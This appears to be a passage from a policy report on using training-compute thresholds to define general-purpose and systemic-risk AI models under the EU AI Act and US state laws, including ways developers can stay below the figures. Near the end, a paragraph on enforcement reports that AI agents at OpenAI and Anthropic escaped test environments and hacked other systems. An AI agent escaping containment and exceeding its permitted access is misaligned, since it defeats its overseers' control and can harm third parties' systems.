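Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computing for a training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, not counting staff or earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore spares universities and small companies from regulation. This protection weakens over time because a dollar buys roughly twice as much computation every two years.

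Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, neither of which can be inferred from the training run.

Heim and Koessler therefore propose compute only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. The law could require some precautions at once, as long as the developer could drop them if the tests showed they were unnecessary. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risk, doing a detailed study only if a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level. They also mention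 the 45-million-user threshold in the Digital Services Act.

Their general rule is that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. By that rule, a compute figure could reasonably trigger a duty to notify or document, but would be a poor basis for the full set of high-risk duties in the 2022 drafts of the AI Act.

### Compute, test scores and declared tasks

The three tests differ on each of the points in Heim and Koessler's argument:

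| | Training compute | Benchmark score | Declared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Work done in training | Performance on the test items | What the provider says the product does |
| Link to generality | Indirect, and only for broad training data | Direct, within the range of the items | Direct, if the declaration is complete |
| When the developer knows it | Before training, as an estimate | After training, or roughly during it | Before training, as a plan |
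| Cost to the developer | A short calculation | Up to thousands of GPU-hours | Filling in a form |
| How an outsider can check it | Chip and cloud records | Repeating the test | Trying undeclared tasks |

Heim and Koessler accept that tests of ability are more informative than compute, but think they take too much work and come too late to be the first filter. They would use compute to select models and then run the tests on those models.

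Heim and Koessler do not discuss declared tasks, which are also inexpensive to collect and available early. But a company can leave out a task and claim it didn't know the model could do it, while a company that hides a large training run has to account for the chips it bought or rented.

The public cannot check compute as easily as benchmark results or declared task counts, because only the developer and its suppliers know how many chips a training run used. As of July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, only one model available in the EU had an officially reported figure above 10^25 FLOP. The figures for others, including GPT-4, were outsiders' estimates. Outside checks therefore require a regulator with the power to demand records. They are harder when a company trains models in its own data centres, because no independent cloud provider can confirm the figures.

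### General-purpose or most advanced?

Lawmakers use compute thresholds to decide whether a model is general-purpose or whether it is among the most advanced. The EU does both, with indicative figures of 10^23 FLOP for GPAI models and 10^25 FLOP for those with systemic risk. People easily confuse the two uses because both thresholds are measured in FLOP, but an argument for one may not support the other.

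Heim and Koessler assume that the most advanced models are general-purpose and ask which of them might cause large-scale harm. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against using it to track a fixed level of ability, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same level with less computation. A definition of general-purpose AI has to mark a fixed level of ability, so their advice counts against defining it by compute.

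Regulators also need to update the two kinds of threshold differently. Heim and Koessler report that the compute behind leading models has grown about fourfold a year, or tenfold in about 20 months. A threshold for the most advanced models has to rise at a similar pace, or it will soon cover models well behind the leading ones. A threshold for general-purpose AI, like a benchmark pass mark, doesn't need to keep rising. If anything, it should fall as training methods improve, because a model can then become general-purpose with less compute.

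Regulators could keep a threshold tied to the same level of ability by counting "effective compute", which adjusts for better training methods. If a new method needs only a quarter of the computation to match an older model, each operation counts as four. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now, because researchers have not agreed how to measure the improvement, and the result depends on which performance test they use.

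The practical advantages are also weaker at the lower level. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 10^23 FLOP would cost about $70,000, which many small companies and universities can afford. On the 1,000 chips in the example above, 10^23 FLOP takes about three days and 10^26 takes about eight years. A regulator might notice a run of 10^26 FLOP by watching the largest data centres, as Erben and colleagues suggest, but a three-day job is hard to distinguish from other computing work. The figure is still easy to calculate and available early at 10^23, which helps a company that wants to know whether the law applies to it but does less to help a regulator catch a company that hides its training runs.

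### The US thresholds

The main US thresholds are meant to identify the most advanced models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to tell the government about such training runs, report how they protected the models from theft and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Heim and Koessler found that no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold by July 2024, so the order was aimed at future models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

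California then used the same figure in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines the models it covers in two steps. A "foundation model" is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. California therefore uses a verbal definition to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and uses compute only to identify the largest ones. The definition's vagueness causes little trouble, because few companies would spend tens of millions of dollars training a model whose generality is in doubt.

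The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators narrowed the bill in response to opposition, raising the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million and removing foundation models below the compute threshold from its scope. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, outside analysts estimated in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations.

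SB 53 also relies on compute being predictable. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model for which it intends to use enough computing power. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions. It must favour definitions that companies can apply early and easily and that outsiders can verify. Heim and Koessler claim largely the same advantages for compute. The law has been in force since January 2026, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) treats which companies it should cover as one of the choices the state still faces.

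The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same two-step definition as California, with the same 10^26 compute threshold and $500 million revenue test. An earlier version also covered smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version leaves them out. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and its amended form in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

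Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that WSGR Data Advisor describes as largely modelled on the other two. It adds independent audits, and most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Congress could still replace these state rules. In July 2026 two House Republicans proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for the most advanced models and vary duties by the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists a Democrat among the bill's first cosponsors. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that nobody had formally introduced it.

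## How does the EU decide which models are general-purpose?

Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act defines general-purpose AI (GPAI) models in words, without a numerical threshold. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act contains a higher figure, 10^25 FLOP, but uses it only to identify the most advanced models.

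### From systems to models

The Council's December 2022 text covered GPAI systems and defined them by what the provider intended. The European Parliament adopted its own version in June 2023, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament's version added a category of "foundation models", defined in almost the same words California's SB 53 later used. The developer of a foundation model would have had its own duties, such as reducing foreseeable risks and documenting the model, whatever its customers did with it.

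The Parliament, the Council and the Commission spent the second half of 2023 negotiating a common text. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and suggested that companies follow codes of conduct instead. In December the negotiators agreed on binding rules in two tiers, with fairly light duties for all GPAI models and heavier ones for models with "systemic risk". The final Act no longer uses the term "foundation model". It still defines a GPAI system, but only as one that runs on a GPAI model and can serve a variety of purposes, so classification now starts with the model.

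When rules apply to models, a company cannot avoid the general-purpose label by splitting one model into several products. The rules also place duties on the developer, which has the information about the model. The European Commission explains that companies building products on a model need to understand it to meet their own obligations. In Gahntz and Pershan's recruitment example, the hiring company could now expect documentation from the model's developer.

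Providers of GPAI models must document them for the regulator and for companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties under certain conditions. The GPAI duties are much lighter than the high-risk requirements in the 2022 drafts.

### The wording of Article 3(63)

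A GPAI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of a variety of systems or applications. This definition applies however the provider offers the model, such as by download or through an API.

The definition mentions models trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". Self-supervised models learn from unlabelled data, for example by predicting the next word of a text. Recital 97 also mentions reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The clause about self-supervision begins with "including where", so such training is an example, not a requirement. A developer therefore cannot escape the definition by training an equally versatile model on less data, which would have been possible under Engler and Renda's definition.

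The Act refers to what the model "is capable of" doing, so the provider's intentions do not matter either. The company with the cooking assistant could not take its language model outside the definition by selling it only as a source of recipes.

The Act does not explain how significant generality differs from the ability to perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission treats them as separate requirements, so a model that lacks either is not general-purpose. But none of the Commission's examples meets one requirement and fails the other, and in practice both seem to depend on how many different things a model can do.

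The word "competently" excludes the crude autocomplete program that Uuk and colleagues worried about, but the Act does not say how competent a model must be. The Commission comes closest to setting a standard when it describes a sound-effects model whose speech is poor because it does not stay consistent over a brief conversation. That example gives developers some idea of what is clearly not good enough, but not of what would be. The Act also sets no minimum number of tasks and no rule for telling two tasks apart.

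The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

### One billion parameters

The recitals add a little detail, including the only number that bears on the basic definition. Recital 98 treats parameter count as one possible sign of generality, and states that models with at least a billion parameters "should be considered" general and competent enough if their developers trained them with self-supervision on a large amount of data. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of GPAI, because they can produce text, audio, images or video flexibly enough to suit many tasks.

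A billion parameters is a low threshold. GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020, and Llama-3.2-1B, which just meets the threshold, scored far below the pass mark of 4.0 that Burden and colleagues favoured. Recital 98 also carries less weight than an article of the Act, because courts use recitals to interpret the law but cannot treat them as binding rules.

The data requirement is vaguer still. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, wrote in its April 2025 *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* that recital 98 does not specify what "a large amount of data" means. A company with a two-billion-parameter model therefore could not tell from the recital whether the law applied to it.

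### The Commission's rule of thumb

The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties for GPAI providers took effect. It had decided against using a task list or benchmarks as the test. The Commission considered a precise list of required abilities and tasks "not feasible" because GPAI models vary so much in what they can do and how people use them. The AI Office had written in April that benchmarks could help in some cases but were "still too immature" to be the basis of a reliable test. Both documents also stress that the test should be easy for companies to check, since many have to find out whether they are covered.

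Training compute met that requirement, and it reflects both of the quantities in recital 98, the number of parameters and the amount of data. The Commission acknowledges that it is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". For that reason, the criterion also depends on what the model can produce:

- The developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train the model.
- The model can generate language, as text or audio, or can generate images or video from text.

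Text includes computer code, and audio includes speech. The Commission treats language as special because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other kind of output allows such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators usually have fewer uses, but the Commission includes them because their output can be varied enough to serve many tasks. A model that only controls a robot arm would not meet the criterion, however much computation its developer used.

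The figure is only indicative, and the legal test is still the wording of Article 3(63). A model that meets the criterion is not a GPAI model if, exceptionally, it is not general or cannot do a wide range of tasks competently. Exceptionally, a model can also be a GPAI model without meeting the criterion, if it is general and competent enough. Companies can use the criterion to get a first answer, which they or the Commission may have to correct. In a footnote, the Commission leaves open the possibility of taking benchmarks into account later.

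The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that ignores them takes a risk. The Commission's short public summary, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives the two conditions without the exceptions, so a small company that read only the summary might mistake 10^23 FLOP for a fixed limit.

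### How the rule works on ten examples

The Commission applies the criterion to ten kinds of model. One took 10^22 FLOP to train, and the other nine took 10^24, ten times the threshold of 10^23.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Does it meet the criterion, according to the Commission? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad text | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
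| Language model with a narrow range of tasks | 10^22 | No | No |
| Transcribing speech | 10^24 | Yes | No, if that is all it can do |
| Reading text aloud | 10^24 | Yes | No, if that is all it can do |
| Composing music from text, including lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No, if that is all it can do |
| Sound effects, with some poor speech | 10^24 | Yes | No, if that is all it can do |
| Sharpening images | 10^24 | Yes | No, if that is all it can do |
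| Repairing damaged images | 10^24 | Yes | No, if that is all it can do |
| Playing chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No, if that is all it can do |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No | No, if that is all it can do |

The transcription model meets the criterion because it produces text and its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. But if it can only turn speech into text, the exception applies, because the model does not perform a wide range of distinct tasks and so falls outside Article 3(63). The chess model used just as much compute but does not meet the criterion, because it cannot generate text, speech, images or video.

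The criterion initially misclassifies six of the Commission's eight examples of specialised models trained with 10^24 FLOP, although the Commission describes such cases as exceptional. The Commission chose the examples to explain the rule, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they do show that companies training large models for transcription or speech will regularly have to rely on the exception. The guidelines don't specify what evidence such a company needs. It would presumably have to describe its training data and show how the model responds when asked to do other tasks.

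The two image-editing examples do not fit the Commission's criterion as worded, which refers to generating images from text. A model that sharpens photographs turns one image into another, so it should fail the criterion, as the chess model does, but the Commission writes that it passes because it can generate images. The April consultation used the same sharpening example under a broader criterion, which covered any model that could generate text or images, so the Commission may have narrowed the criterion without updating its reasoning. The mistake does not affect the result here, because the model is too narrow to count as general-purpose either way.

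The Commission treats an image generator as usually performing many tasks but a music generator as performing only one. Yet someone could use an image generator to make logos, portraits and floor plans, and a music generator to make lullabies, film scores and advertising jingles. Under Engler and Renda's rule, which separates tasks by the form of the response, each generator would perform a single task. The Commission may think that pictures have more uses than songs, which is plausible, but it does not explain how it counts them. Its example gives makers of music models a clear answer, but the maker of a model that produces, say, three-dimensional objects would have to guess whether the model is general-purpose.

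None of the ten examples is a general-purpose model that fails the criterion, but the AI Office had included one in April. That model was trained only on speech and generated neither text nor images. The AI Office concluded that it should count as general-purpose anyway, because benchmarks showed that its abilities were similar in range and level to those of general-purpose text models. The July criterion includes speech, so the model now meets it. The April example still shows that the AI Office was willing to accept benchmark results as evidence in a particular case.

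### Why the figure rose tenfold

In April 2025 the AI Office proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which it considered typical for a billion-parameter model that could generate text or images. By July the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^23 FLOP. It still described the figure as the approximate compute used to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, and so as recital 98's criterion expressed in compute.

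The Commission changed the set of models it used for comparison. It explains in a footnote that several of the April examples had used less than 10^23 FLOP. Academic groups and non-profits had trained those models for research only, and the Commission decided that they did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover.

This reasoning concerns who trains a model and why, not what the model can do. A university's model trained with 3 × 10^22 FLOP may be as versatile as a company's model trained with the same amount. Excluding the university's model from the comparison makes sense if the purpose is to spare researchers and match commercial practice, but it is not evidence that generality begins at 10^23 FLOP. The Commission says only that the figure is typical at the time of writing. If companies keep training small models on more and more data, the same reasoning would raise the threshold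 again, even though better training methods let developers make a general-purpose model with less computation.

The higher threshold also implies a stricter reading of "a large amount of data". By the standard formula for dense language models, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^22 FLOP after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion. The tenfold increase also spares some small developers, whose models no longer reach the threshold.

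The figure had more legal weight in the April version. The AI Office planned to presume that a text or image model above the figure was general-purpose, and that one below it was not, unless evidence showed otherwise. Under the July text, the figure is an indicative criterion, and a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary.

The Commission also dropped an example about programming. In April, it listed a model trained only on code, using 10^23 FLOP, as out of scope because the provider could argue that the model did only a narrow set of tasks. The July guidelines count code as text, so a large model trained only on code now meets the criterion, and its provider has no official example to rely on. The guidelines leave open whether writing, testing, explaining and translating programs is one task or several.

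The consultation ran from 22 April to 22 May 2025, and the European Commission says that hundreds of stakeholders contributed. In April the AI Office had called compute the best metric currently available for legal certainty. In July, after the consultation, the Commission still called a criterion that includes compute the most suitable approach at present, and it promised to keep looking for alternatives that small companies could apply fairly easily. It also consulted the Joint Research Centre's pool of experts, the advisory effort that produced Burden and colleagues' benchmark proposal.

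### Small models on either side of the line

The annex to the guidelines lists eight models with roughly a billion parameters, which the Commission used to justify the threshold. It does not name them. In order of training compute, they are:

| Type of model | Parameters | Amount of training | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 |
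| Image | 1 billion | 200,000 chip-hours | about 10^23 |
| Language | 600 million | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Language | 2.6 billion | about 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Language | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Language | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| Language | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Language | 1 billion | 370,000 chip-hours | 6.5 × 10^23 |

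The largest model in the list is the only language model below the threshold. The smallest is above it because its developer trained it on about 11 times as much text as the largest.

The guidelines therefore conflict with the recital they are based on. The 3.8-billion-parameter model has nearly four times the parameters given in recital 98, and 3.3 trillion tokens is a large amount of text by most standards, so the recital suggests that the model is general-purpose, while the criterion suggests that it is not. The 600-million-parameter model meets the criterion but has fewer parameters than the recital's marker. Both models would have been above the April threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

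The Commission could resolve the conflict by applying the exceptions. The larger model is below the compute threshold but still counts as general-purpose if it is general and competent enough. The provider of the smaller model could argue that the model cannot do many tasks competently. But in both cases somebody has to examine what the model can do, and the compute threshold was supposed to make that unnecessary for most companies.

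The image model is so close to the threshold that the assumed utilisation determines which side it falls on. The Commission's assumption of 50 per cent gives 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, but 45 per cent would give 9.7 × 10^22, just below the threshold. Because the permitted error is 30 per cent, the provider of such a model could reasonably report a figure on either side.

The annex supports the claim that companies now often use more than 10^23 FLOP to train models of about this size. It contains no information about what the eight models can do, so it cannot show that 10^23 FLOP is the threshold at which models become general-purpose.

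### Models with systemic risk

The Act's upper tier covers GPAI models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the law presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. Besides meeting the ordinary duties, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

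A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects companies to estimate their compute before the main training run, so a notification may be due before the model is finished. The provider reports the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how it made the estimate. It can also argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

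Only the upper figure is part of the Act. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it by delegated act "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. A delegated act takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period. The Commission can change the lower figure by revising its guidelines. But the legislature would have to amend the Act to make that figure a binding threshold, because the Act does not let the Commission do so by delegated act.

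Political pressure has centred on the upper figure, 10^25 FLOP. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, citing an internal note that MLex had seen. The review presumably concerns the upper figure, since the lower one is not in legislation.

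The Commission put a review on the list but had not committed to a new figure by April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months, so it may soon cover more than the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues recommended. Raising the threshold would move some models from the upper tier to the lower one, but they would still be general-purpose.

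### The law in December 2026

The European Commission approved the content of its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) in July 2025 but did not formally adopt them until November 2025. They are available in all 24 official EU languages.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act but left the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) unchanged. It came into force on 27 July 2026. It changes the definition of a safety component and adds definitions for small and medium-sized companies. It does not amend Articles 51 to 55, which contain the 10^25 presumption, the notification rules and the providers' duties, and it preserves the Commission's power to change the upper threshold.

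Two other changes make the classification more important. The AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising most AI systems built on a GPAI model that the same provider, or another company in its group, developed. Whether a model is general-purpose can therefore determine which authority supervises the products built on it. The amending regulation also postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems, which were central to the Commission's original proposal, to December 2027 and August 2028. The GPAI rules, which were not in that proposal, are already in force.

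Those rules have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce them in the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman said that it could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

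The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have checked by then whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their risk-management duties.

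The first major enforcement case concerns companies whose models are plainly general-purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the first test of the rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned both companies. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

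Neither company is likely to deny that its models can do a wide range of tasks, so the case will probably not settle whether 10^23 FLOP is a sensible threshold. But it may clarify how the Act treats research. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that a research exemption excludes the companies' internal tests from the Act. Article 3(63) contains one such exemption, for models in development that are not yet on the market. A court would then have to decide whether a model that escapes during testing is still only a research model.

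## How can a compute threshold be avoided, and which models does it misclassify?

A developer can stay below a compute threshold by training its model less, which usually produces a weaker model. The developer can also do part of the work in ways the law does not count, which need not weaken the model. How much work can go uncounted depends on what the regulator counts as training compute.

### What counts towards the total

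The European Commission measures training compute differently for the two tiers. For the lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, it counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the upper threshold, 10^25 FLOP, it counts "cumulative" compute, which generally means all computation that adds to the model's abilities. This includes computation used to generate synthetic (AI-generated) training data that is not publicly available.

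| Computation | Counts towards 10^23? | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the model's parameters, including in fine-tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Producing attempts in reinforcement learning | Unclear | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | No | Yes, including discarded data |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No | No |
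| Training a reward model, which scores answers during training | No | No |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No | No |
| Testing the finished model | No | No |

Some of the exclusions are easy to justify. Testing a model does not improve it, and engineers learn from a failed experiment, but it leaves nothing in the final model. A company also cannot stay below 10^25 FLOP by calling the first half of a training run an experiment and then building on the result, because the Commission counts the compute used to produce any existing parameters that the final model reuses.

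The rule on synthetic data is easier to exploit. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts towards the upper threshold, unless the developer publishes the data. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because they may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to generate data and 8 × 10^24 to train on them. Its total is 1.2 × 10^25 if it keeps the data private and 8 × 10^24 if it publishes them, so publishing takes the model below the threshold. Most companies would not want to give competitors their training data, but one that already releases its models openly might lose little.

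Erben and colleagues wanted to exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data from a model's training total. They wanted to treat companies that generate their own data the same as companies that buy it, and a buyer may not know how many samples the seller discarded. But recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts.

Under the narrower rule for the lower figure, it is unclear how much of the compute used in reinforcement learning counts. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and the software adjusts the model's parameters according to which attempts did well. The adjustments clearly count, but it is unclear under the guidelines whether making the attempts contributes "directly". Erben and colleagues would include attempts that depend on the current state of the model. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the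 board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it about 10^11, so counting only the adjustments would leave out more than 99 per cent of the compute.

The difference can decide a language model's status. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^22 FLOP for a model's initial training, then 2 × 10^22 on attempts and 5 × 10^21 on adjustments. The total is 9.5 × 10^22 without the attempts and 1.15 × 10^23 with them. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a developer that wants to stay outside the rules can choose the reading that gives the lower total.

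### The margin of error

A provider may estimate its compute by any method, as long as the result is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. It could therefore report 10^23 FLOP, which does not exceed the threshold, for a model that actually took 1.3 × 10^23. Three of the eight models in the Commission's annex are within about 30 per cent of the threshold.

The margin does not allow a provider to subtract 30 per cent from its calculated compute, since the lower figure would not be its best judgement. But the provider can choose the method that gives the lower result. Erben and colleagues found that estimates based on hardware and estimates based on model design differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If the hardware method gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, the design method might give 9.3 × 10^22, and both could be honest estimates.

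Erben and colleagues proposed making providers report both estimates and using the geometric mean, which here is 1.1 × 10^23. That would put the model above the threshold and prevent the provider from choosing which estimate counts. It would also add paperwork, which the Commission wanted to limit for small companies.

### Small models with large teachers

A distilled model, or "student", learns from the worked answers of a larger "teacher" rather than only from web text, so it can reach a given level of capability with less training compute. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher towards the student's total.

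Suppose a company has a teacher with 400 billion parameters that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The teacher writes 100 billion tokens of explanations and solved problems. The company adds them to the training data of a student with 3 billion parameters, which processes 5 trillion tokens in all:

- Training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP.
- Writing the explanations took 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^11 = 8 × 10^22 FLOP. The factor is 2 instead of 6 because the teacher processes the tokens without adjusting its parameters.
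- Training the student took 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^22 FLOP.

Only the compute used to train the student counts towards the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, so the student falls below it. If the compute used to generate the teacher's text also counted, the total would be 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

Counting the teacher's training compute as well would be too broad, because it would put every student of this teacher in the upper tier, even one that had learned only to transcribe speech. Erben and colleagues also point out that nobody can reliably work out how much of a student's ability came from its teacher. A developer that uses the teacher through an API may not know how much compute was used to train it.

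Erben and colleagues suggest a compromise that counts some of the teacher's work. A teacher can supply its probabilities for each possible next token instead of writing text. They would count the computation behind these probabilities, because it is closely tied to one training run, but not the computation behind text, which can be reused. If the teacher in the example supplied probabilities for all 5 trillion tokens, its work would come to 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 44 times the student's own training. But a developer could keep this work from being counted by having the teacher write text.

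Meyers and colleagues, writing in November 2025 for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, say distillation is common in the release of popular general-purpose models, which typically come in several sizes. They conclude that smaller models can often match or approach the performance of larger ones, particularly on narrowly defined tasks.

The benchmark scores that Burden and colleagues published support this. For example, DeepSeek's distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored higher than a Llama model with 11 billion. Such models may still exceed the EU threshold, however. By the standard formula, a model with 7 billion parameters passes 10^23 FLOP after about 2.4 trillion tokens, and developers now often train much smaller models on more tokens than that. The models most likely to stay below the threshold are very small, or learn mostly from a teacher model and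 need little other data.

Evidence on very small models comes mainly from mathematics. Erben and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on synthetic data raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 per cent on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. The fine-tuning used only about 2 per cent as much compute as the original training. Models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80 per cent.

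However, a model can score high on one benchmark without being general. Erben and colleagues note that smaller models seem to lack the flexibility to reason across different fields, and cite 2025 research that found a marked improvement at about 1.6 billion parameters. A student model below the threshold may therefore be far more capable than expected from its compute but still do fewer things than its teacher. The regulator would have to test the student to find out how general it is.

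Distillation can also be hard to detect. Meyers and colleagues write that some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, appear to have been trained using competitors' models without any agreement. A developer that does this has a reason not to disclose that it used a teacher model.

### Computation after training

A compute threshold also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer questions. A model with 3 billion parameters needs about 6 × 10^12 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. A company can have it write 100 answers and show the customer only the best one, which takes 100 times as much computation and often gives a better result.

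Erben and colleagues accept this gap because the companies and customers who use a model decide how much computation goes into each answer. The extra computation also costs money every time, which makes it less attractive as a way around the law. And it probably does more to improve a model's performance on tasks it can already attempt than to widen the range of tasks. But the legal definition requires competence as well as range, so a model that does many things poorly could qualify once it uses more computation per answer.

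Work after the initial training can change a model considerably. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same loss after initial training, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster at about the time developers used more reinforcement learning and let models reason at length before answering. These changes came within a few months of one another, so their effects are hard to separate. One of Epoch AI's four measures, a set of programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

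### A fixed figure in a changing field

Any fixed threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model as capable as one trained with 10^23 FLOP in July 2025 would need about 3.3 × 10^22 a year later and 1.1 × 10^22 in July 2027. By then the right threshold would be close to the 10^22 that the AI Office first proposed and the Commission abandoned.

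Nobody knows the true rate, and recent evidence is hard to interpret. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss (the loss after initial training) of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

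That calculation does not show that training became seven times as efficient, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, which a threshold measured in FLOP would count. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its initial training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the sudden drop came from both delayed improvements in method and a large increase in compute.

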